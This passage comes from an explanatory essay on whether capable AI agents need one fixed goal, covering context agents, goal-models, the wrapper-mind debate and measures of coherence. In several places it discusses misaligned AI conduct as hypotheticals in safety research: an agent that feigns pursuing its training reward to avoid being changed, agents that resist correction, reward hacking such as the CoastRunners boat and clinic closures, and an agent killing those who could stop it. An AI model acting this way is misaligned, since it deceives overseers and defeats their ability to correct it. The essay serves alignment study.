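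He thinks people lack a utility function over momentary states too, since nobody wants the world frozen forever in its single best state. Utility functions over entire histories avoid that problem but are too general to be informative, as with the twitching creature. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* argues that we have no reason to assume an AI system will have a utility function over momentary states either. Contexts fall in between, because one of their states can represent a pattern that takes time, such as being out shopping.

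The starting reward still roughly ranks the world's states by whether they contain groceries for the agent. A defender of global objectives could point out that this ranking is non-trivial and the same in every context. But we can predict very little from it. We could expect the agent to come home with food, but we couldn't say whether it would endanger the neighbours.

### Two contexts that disagree about a bicycle

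A small example shows how much the transition rule matters. A bicycle can stand by the front door or in the shed. In the context "get ready to go", it is worth 3 by the door and 0 in the shed. In the context "secure the house", these values are reversed. Every real action subtracts 1, so in either context, an agent that finds the bicycle in the wrong place gains 3 − 1 = 2 by moving it.

The starting reward is 10 for reaching the state "all done". The starting context forecasts that each of the two abstract actions leads there.

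| Where the bicycle is | State the agent infers at the start | Action it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| In the shed | Not ready to go | Get ready to go |
| By the door, unlocked | House not secure | Secure the house |
| By the door, locked | All done | None |

Starting from the shed, the agent wheels the bicycle to the door. It then returns to the starting context, infers that the house is not secure, and wheels the bicycle back. Each round trip costs 2, and the starting reward of 10 never arrives. The two lower contexts meanwhile count a combined gain of 4 per trip, because each achieves exactly what it was opened for. If we try to explain the movements by where the bicycle ends up, we get the same contradiction as with the three foods:

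value(door) > value(shed) > value(door)

Steiner's rule against endless planning doesn't help, because this agent acts after every round of planning. Correcting the forecasts wouldn't be enough either. The agent would then expect neither action to lead to "all done", but it would have no better action to choose, like Dietterich's robot in its two-room loop.

If we change only the transition rule, so that "secure the house" opens a context that gives 3 for a locked bicycle wherever it stands, an agent that finds the bicycle by the door locks it there. This takes one action and gains 3 − 1 = 2, while wheeling it to the shed and locking it there takes two actions and gains 3 − 2 = 1. The agent then infers that everything is done and stops. Its starting context, starting reward and forecasts are the same as before.

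The two opposed rewards can also coexist without a cycle. Suppose the starting context tracks the time of day and leads to "get ready to go" only in the morning and to "secure the house" only at night. The bicycle then moves twice a day. "By the door in the morning, in the shed at night" is a sound ranking that doesn't need to mention the active subtask. Opposed contexts cause a wasteful cycle when the result of one makes the agent open the other. If something else, such as the clock, controls the switch, they may be parts of one sensible objective.

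### What the design is for

Steiner admits that context agents are "pretty impractical" as he defines them. Searching for the best policy in a context can be hard, and he sets aside the problem of inferring the current state from the agent's entire history. He also notes that clever structures have tended to do worse than large systems trained end to end, and that his design doesn't suit that kind of training.

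An agent might learn its own contexts without supervision, since each one is a self-contained summary of part of the world. But a new context must both be a good summary and consist of plans that the existing contexts can carry out, and contexts that do both are hard to find.

He is mainly interested in describing human values. People who want to do good usually have a vague idea of what that would look like, and they turn it into more concrete tasks. A context agent keeps this structure, including the common sense about which tasks are reasonable ways to pursue the idea.

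He also hopes it would reduce Goodhart's law, where a measure stops being a good measure when it is pursued too hard. An agent with the goal "do good things" might find the easiest outcome that technically qualifies, then kill anyone who could stop it. In a context agent, the same goal might open a context for choosing a cause, then one for curing malaria, and the agent would cure malaria. The available contexts exclude most of the strange plans before any search begins.

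Steiner compares this to a quantilizer, a proposed kind of agent that picks at random from the better options in a trusted set instead of taking the best one. He is inclined to treat a plan that people can understand as a legitimate expression of what they value, whereas someone who believes in a true utility function would say that the agent is giving up better outcomes to be safe.

This argument depends heavily on the lower contexts, each of which still maximises a reward. If the malaria context rewarded fewer recorded cases and allowed the agent to close clinics, closing them might be the best plan. A narrow set of actions makes such plans rarer, but someone has to get both the actions and the reward right in every context, whereas a conventional design has only one reward. Steiner accepts that the contexts would have to contain a lot of information learned from people, and that this conflicts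 with his hope that the agent could learn them unsupervised.

One commenter on the post thought separate contexts were too rigid and proposed an alternative in which many models are active at once, for different lengths of time, and any model can point to any other. For example, the model "I am in the store" stays active for the whole visit, while "I am looking for noodles" comes and goes. A context would then be a cluster of models that mostly point to one another, like someone's knowledge of chess strategy. Steiner agreed that this would be more powerful and more like human thought, but he preferred his own version for alignment because it is closer to how people imagine their thinking and makes a fixed, understandable goal easier to talk about.

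The same commenter objected that the protection against Goodhart's law amounts to telling the agent not to think creatively, since creativity means making connections that don't come immediately to mind. Steiner thought this was half right. A context agent can choose an action such as "design a new solution", and a search within a complicated context can turn up surprising answers. But its rewards apply only within their own contexts and don't extend to new kinds of situation, which he regards as a key feature of the design. (Whether a capable agent would keep them separate is the main point at issue in the argument for a single fixed goal.)

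Another commenter planned to model people as hierarchical planners to infer their goals, and Steiner suggested a test. Suppose he loses a racing game. He may not have wanted to win, or he may just drive badly. If records of his play show that he drives badly whatever he is trying to do, an observer can take the bad driving as given and look for the simplest higher goal that fits the rest. In the bicycle example, the observer would learn what each context does before guessing the agent's goal.

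### Goals that don't score every outcome

Steiner drops the single utility function but still gives every context a numerical reward. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) questions numerical rewards as well. A goal-model is like a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be.

Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function scores any state of the world or course of events, so in practice it usually depends on simple features that exist almost everywhere, such as how much people consume. A goal-model, such as an architect's idea of a great cathedral, includes how the parts fit together. It can guide each decision about the building, but the architect may be unable to say how much worse a rival design is, or what chance of one cathedral would be worth a given chance of another.

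Such an architect doesn't have circular preferences like those of the agent with the bicycle, but the architect's ranking has gaps, because many of the options below the ideal are unranked. Context agents have some of both properties. Their starting reward covers the whole trip but only in a few rough states, and the detail is in contexts that each apply to one part of the trip.

Ngo compares pursuing a goal-model to a rocket locked onto a target, which keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. This kind of correction works best close to the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company, for example, can't get there by small corrections and first has to choose between plans based on how likely they are to succeed.

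That seems to put a comparison of outcomes back at the top, with steering below it. Ngo suggests that the criteria for the comparison come from another steering process, in which people try to maintain a view of themselves, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". They choose goals and plans that fit this view and avoid evidence against it. The top of the hierarchy would then be a fairly stable self-image that the person preserves rather than maximises.

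Someone in the discussion asked where these identities come from. One reply was that they come from whatever once produced rewards in the brain, and that an established identity can withstand a lot of punishment. People sometimes endure torture without giving theirs up. If this is right, reward may shape the top level without remaining its goal, as Hubinger and colleagues warned about trained systems.

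Ngo says the idea is still "inchoate", partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is. He hasn't yet specified how an agent would choose between two plans that both fit its identity, so the idea is harder to test than Steiner's proposal.

A commenter on *On Goal-Models* described a hierarchy much like Steiner's, in which wanting to see family leads to "go to Chicago" and then to "book a flight". The commenter added that information also travels upwards, so a traveller who finds the flights too expensive may reconsider Chicago. Steiner's definition doesn't pass a lower context's costs back to the context that opened it. If the starting context had received that information and counted the effort, it could have learned to avoid the bicycle.

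## The argument that a capable agent needs one fixed goal at the top

No one has built a context agent, and a sceptic could doubt that one would become very capable. Many writers on AI risk assume that AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at least equal to a person's, would be organised differently. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* describes this assumption in order to question it. On this view, an AGI would have a single terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake. An outermost loop would aim at this goal and decide which of the AGI's abilities to use and when. Control would run only downwards from this loop, so nothing the AGI learned or thought inside it could change the goal.

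In this argument, an AGI's abilities come from routines that run inside a loop with a permanent goal. The goal "maximise paperclips" contains no information about how to win at chess, so an AGI with that goal would win by running a routine that aims at winning. nostalgebraist accepts that a capable AI would have many such routines, and asks why they need the loop.

People seem to manage without a fixed goal at the top. They became far more capable than other apes even though their goals often change, and they are sometimes glad of the change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk, describes human intelligence as the ability to follow consequences from one domain into another. For example, a chess move wins a game, which helps win a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car to fetch milk from the supermarket. nostalgebraist replies that someone can plan such a chain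 without organizing their whole life as a single chain.

Whether an agent's goals are fixed is separate from whether they are consistent. An agent could have consistent preferences this year and different ones next year. The coherence tests for the number game and the three foods detect contradictions in what an agent does under one set of values, but they don't show that those values should last.

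In a follow-up, *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) named agents with the loop "wrapper-minds". A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of disordered magnets at thirty. A wrapper-mind would keep the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship forever and use an adult's abilities to pursue it. Designers have built a few systems with something like the loop, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, which has a search procedure around a trained network. But the network plays well without the search, so even there most of the skill doesn't come from the wrapper.

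Humans are good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require a fixed goal, but weaker evidence about agents that training has optimized much further.

### Ruthenis's case for the loop

Thane Ruthenis's reply, *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, depends on how training works and makes no claim that every intelligent thing needs a fixed goal. Evolution and gradient descent (which adjusts a network in many small steps) both keep correcting an agent by some standard, and the corrections get smaller as the agent improves. Call the standard R. With a refinement that Ruthenis added in the comments, the argument runs as follows:

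1. In a simple or familiar environment, an agent can score well on R with a stock of heuristics, rules of thumb that needn't mention R.
2. In a varied enough environment, any stock that fits in the agent's memory will fail somewhere.
3. To keep scoring well, the agent needs a generator that produces new heuristics while it acts.
4. The generator must rank above the heuristics so that it can suppress or edit the ones that stop serving R.
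5. New heuristics will reliably serve R in unfamiliar situations only if the generator is aimed at R.
6. Some situations leave so few resources that the agent fails unless it spends them all on R, so training gradually removes its other goals.

Training therefore pushes agents towards pursuing only R. Ruthenis doesn't expect this process to fully succeed. It may stop halfway, as it did with people, or aim the generator at an imperfect substitute for R.

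The generator doesn't need to plan every movement. One commenter doubted that an agent could search for the best action all the time, since learned heuristics take much less computation. Ruthenis answered that an agent can search among high-level plans, choose "make coffee", and leave the muscle movements to habit. This is the kind of hierarchy Sutton and colleagues studied, except that the controller's goal is permanent.

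Examples from hierarchical reinforcement learning support the early steps of the argument. The flat agent in Dayan and Hinton's maze relied on its table, and the two-room robot relied on its habit of leaving by the nearest door. These heuristics failed when circumstances changed.

Ranking above the heuristics is also not enough. In the two-room maze, Root ranked above both subtasks and had the right objective, but it couldn't interrupt or rewrite either of them. Step 4 requires the power to edit the heuristics, which Sutton and colleagues' controller has to a limited extent, since it can stop an option early.

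### What selection leaves open

In the main reply to *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a commenter distinguishes how an agent's motivation is organised from what it is motivated to do. An agent might have one outer loop, a set of competing control loops or a hierarchy of subagents. With any of these structures, it might pursue R, something that usually accompanies R, or something else. The commenter argues that selecting for R determines neither the agent's structure nor what it pursues.

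If an agent wants X but understands that training will alter it unless it scores well on R, it will score well on R and look the same in training as an agent that wants R. Ruthenis responded that this agent has in effect become an R-pursuer, except in situations where it would stop pretending, and that more varied training leaves fewer of those. The commenter answered that the agent pursues X throughout, since what it does in the remaining situations depends on X, and that the number of situations training hasn't covered is practically unlimited.

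The commenter also suspected that the argument is a tautology. If every failure to pursue R is blamed on training that was too weak or too uniform, the argument amounts to the claim that selecting hard enough for an R-pursuer produces one. It can predict the result of a real training run only if someone specifies beforehand how much variety is enough. That much variety might also be unattainable. If removing a wrong goal takes a trillion episodes, an agent that adopts the goal in the first million may learn to resist correction long before training ends.

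Two examples show how an agent's own behaviour can block selection. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, a boat happens to circle in a lagoon early in training and scores points for it. The points reinforce the circling, so the boat rarely reaches the finish line and is rarely rewarded for finishing. In the second example, researchers take a strong chess program and start rewarding it only for sending its king out unprotected among enemy pawns. The program has learned to protect its king, so it never makes the move and never receives the reward that would change its behaviour.

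The commenter agreed that a capable agent needs a generator of new heuristics but saw no reason to put it in charge. A habit such as "in an unfamiliar place, work out how to get back to a familiar one" could call on the generator and store the result for later. The generator would then be a tool for whichever goal was active. The half-cheetah's skills work like this on a small scale, because the same library serves opposite tasks. The example shows that skills can be redirected, but controllers still direct them, so it doesn't show that an agent can do without something in charge.

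### From the reward to the goal behind it

Ruthenis conceded that an agent learns only from rewards it encounters, and revised the argument by replacing R with G, the natural goal that a reward scheme is built around. In an improved *CoastRunners*, G would be winning the race. If the training varies so that the agent has to race in three dimensions or in space, design the fastest ship, or train the best pilot, winning is the only thing that earns reward in every version.

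To succeed at such tasks on the first try, the agent has to be inventive, so training must reward useful inventions more than random ones. Those inventions have to be useful for something, which Ruthenis argues can only be G. A training process good enough to produce general inventiveness would then also aim it at G, and a process that didn't do so would probably not produce general inventiveness at all.

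The commenter rejected this step. When a trainer gives a dog treats for sitting, what the dog learns depends on what it already does and on whether it likes the treats, so the reward scheme alone doesn't determine a goal. Inventiveness can also help an agent pursue its own goals. People, for example, use much the same problem-solving skills on the savannah, in a classroom and at work.

Ruthenis has a fairly strong answer to this. Suppose a boat-racing agent learns to circle once before winning each race. Training will change the circling only in ways that help the agent win, probably by making the circle shorter. To cultivate the circling for its own sake, the agent would have to understand its training well enough to manipulate it, and by then training would have been shaping the generator for a long time. But a long period of shaping needn't leave exactly one goal.

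The argument also depends on what varies in training. In Ruthenis's races, everything varies except the goal, but in the training of HiPER and Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, each request also sets a new goal. A generator would score well there by taking its goal from each request, and badly by pursuing a single G across all of them. By Ruthenis's reasoning, more varied requests should therefore push an agent towards treating its goal as an input. A defender could say that the common goal is "do what the request asks", but that standard isn't context-invariant.

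### Fight, merge or negotiate

Rob Bensinger, replying to nostalgebraist, gave a different reason to expect fixed goals. He argued that an agent whose goals keep changing resembles a group of agents fighting over the same resources. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf with different goals at every full moon. So once human Alice is capable enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. If she keeps turning on a switch that the werewolf keeps turning off, both waste their effort, and both may prefer to become one agent with a compromise goal. Neither needs a stable goal to begin with, and they can agree that stability is best while disagreeing about whose goal to keep.

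The two-room robot is much like Alice's switch, with one policy taking it out of the room and another taking it back. Yet its policies never fight or merge, because neither has information about the other or a way to change it. Bensinger's argument applies to parts that are strong enough and have enough options to act against each other. Designers of hierarchical learners normally prevent that, for instance by giving HIRO's worker no way to rewrite its manager's reward. The robot's endless loop is therefore not evidence against Bensinger's argument, but these learners don't provide an example of a merger either.

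Quintin Pope expects parts of an agent with different values to negotiate. Shard theory, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023), treats values as influences on decisions, with different situations activating different values. In his reply to nostalgebraist, Pope describes a learning system as having a spread of possible values that depends heavily on the situation and changes with experience. Suppose someone has values such as "don't steal" and "be nice", which give little help in choosing a charity. The person considers utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. It works well for choosing charities, but it also has implications for stealing and being nice. The old values still apply there, so when utilitarianism conflicts with them, the person can modify it, restrict it to charities or reject it.

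Pope also thinks that sufficiently rational parts would agree on a joint policy under which no part could do better without another doing worse. An agent with such a policy would act as though it had a utility function.

The courier's van shows why. In the morning, the courier approves a detour that uses 3 litres of fuel to deliver one extra parcel. In the afternoon, with a different order in force, the courier refuses a detour that would use 1 litre to deliver one extra parcel. Reversing both decisions would deliver just as many parcels and save 2 litres. The simplest way to avoid all such losses is to count a parcel as worth the same number of litres, p, throughout the day, and to choose the plan with the highest value of:

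p × parcels delivered − litres used

Any p between 1 and 3 avoids this particular loss. The formula doesn't mention the order in force, so it is a context-invariant objective.

This is probably the best argument for a single standard, and it fits the fuel maze, where one subtask gave fuel no value and the next did much worse for lack of it. But it supports a common standard only for things the agent can trade against each other. It doesn't determine what p should be or rule out a different p next year if nothing carries over. If fuel does carry over, this year's courier has a reason to restrain next year's, and Bensinger's argument applies again.

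DragonGod argues in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* that fixed terminal goals are the wrong way to think about intelligent systems. Fear, play and friendship presumably helped mammals reproduce, but mammals seem to value them for their own sake. DragonGod calls the post low-confidence speculation. The example is good evidence that selection for one standard can leave an agent with several values, which counts against Ruthenis's claim that training removes every goal except one. It doesn't show what such an agent would do if it could redesign itself.

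One commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* thought that agents would gradually resolve the conflicts they cared about between their contextual values. The commenter thought they still wouldn't want to maximise one function everywhere, because that would mean giving up values they already had. Another objected that such agents could build a separate maximiser, since one can always wrap a mind in a loop that scores plans. That is a good reason to think such wrapper-minds are possible, but it has no bearing on whether the agents who built one needed a fixed goal to become capable.

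### Coordination without a goal at the top

We can't tell from hierarchical learners whether a capable agent needs a global objective at the top. Their designers put a task reward there because they wanted a task done, so its presence isn't evidence of a general requirement. These systems' failures are more informative because they show that something has to coordinate the subtasks. The vehicle ran out of fuel and the robot walked in circles even though each subtask was working as designed. A goal could do that, but so could training, a system of prices or a transition rule.

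In Yudkowsky's own account, an agent can be coherent without an internal enforcer. He compares coherence to the light in a laser, where local relations between the parts add up to a global pattern although no internal mechanism imposes it at every point. Suppose an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, exchanges that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple. Training that penalises the loss will alter one of the trades, and after many such corrections the trades will be roughly consistent with one another. The Bellman equation similarly produces a global pattern from local relations, in this case between the values of successive states.

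Yudkowsky still considers utility relevant. He argues that it is the only known structure that so many coherence theorems point to, and that powerful agents will approximate it imperfectly. His view therefore supports an observer describing the agent as having a single objective, but it doesn't require any part of the agent to contain that objective.

Option-critic is a small example of coordination by training. The weakness of such coordination is that it stops adapting when training stops. If training has taught the courier's drivers to use up to 2 litres of fuel on a parcel, they'll keep doing so during a shortage.

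Prices can keep adjusting, and an agent's choices can adjust with them. Suppose a driver earns £4 for each parcel and pays £2 for each litre of fuel. The driver refuses a morning detour that would cost £6 to earn £4, and accepts an afternoon one that costs £2. If a shortage raises the price to £5 a litre, the driver refuses both, without retraining or comparing whole days. Economic Hierarchical Q-learning coordinates its subtasks in roughly this way, but its subsidies come from the parent's estimates of task reward, so they pass on a global objective that somebody has already supplied. In an ordinary market, prices arise from what many buyers and sellers want, and no participant needs to rank outcomes for the whole economy.

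Markets also correct planners who use bad measures. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes markets and evolution as outer levels that provide a ground truth for the optimisers inside them. A firm can plan its work by a misleading target for years, but if it keeps losing money it will eventually close. No one has to intend this result. But this correction works by letting firms fail, so an agent that can't survive its first serious mistake can't rely on it.

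In a context agent, the transition rule coordinates the parts. Changing only that rule stopped the agent from moving its bicycle back and forth between the door and the shed. But a person made the change, knowing that the bicycle should end up locked. An agent repairing its own rule in an unfamiliar situation would need some way to tell a good repair from a bad one, and Ruthenis's argument is hardest to avoid in that case.

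A modest test might still be enough to identify a good repair. The rule "Don't undo what another context has just done" would stop the bicycle from being moved back and forth without ranking any outcomes, though it might leave the bicycle unlocked by the door. The same rule would not help in the fuel maze, where no subtask undoes another's work. To avoid an empty tank, the agent has to estimate later consequences on a scale that lets it compare them with the drawbacks of refuelling now. That scale could come from a goal, a price or past training, and the agent needs it only for as long as the plan lasts.

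### Does capability bring coherence?

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguishes two properties that this debate tends to confuse. A system is internally coherent in a given set of situations if its parts work towards the same goal. It is behaviourally flexible if it can get around obstacles to its goal. A rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever, and walks six when the lever is further away, has some of both. An ant infected with a certain parasite forages for itself by day but climbs a blade of grass at night, where a grazing animal may eat it, so it isn't coherent over a whole day. A system could also pursue a series of inconsistent goals and be very good at reaching each one. The post treats having the same preferences across contexts as an assumption beyond these two properties.

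Whether coherence increases with capability is partly an empirical question. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, asked people to judge how coherent various entities are. The questions covered how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Respondents rated a thermostat as more coherent than Google.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues later measured something narrower in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They ran AI models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the errors into bias, the part that is the same on average in every run, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

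incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has an incoherence of 0, because all its error is bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has an incoherence of 1, because its average is right. If a model alternates between 7 and 11, its average is 9, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, so its incoherence is 0.8.

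The paper found that errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned and acted. The effect of model size depended on the task, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This is some evidence against the idea that greater capability automatically makes an agent's failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics on the forum LessWrong argue that this line of work mixes different meanings of coherence, and that the survey's question about a single utility function favours simple entities, since a more intelligent agent can manage more complicated and less closely related goals. They add that an agent with complicated goals does not necessarily undermine itself. One critic suggested distinguishing how well an agent's parts work together, relative to how well they could, from how much the agent can put together at all. Someone who has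 just learned some theorems, for example, may be able to solve more problems while understanding less of how their knowledge fits together. Another critic pointed out that an agent that solves new problems through long chains of reasoning must keep those chains consistent, and that AI companies are deliberately training for this.

Measuring incoherence by variance also gives odd results for hierarchical learners. Dietterich's looping robot fails the same way on every run, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0, even though it failed the earlier coherence test. The robot on the slippery floor takes a different number of walks to reach its charging pad each time. Much of its error would therefore count as incoherence, although its controller has one fixed objective and chooses the best skill available.
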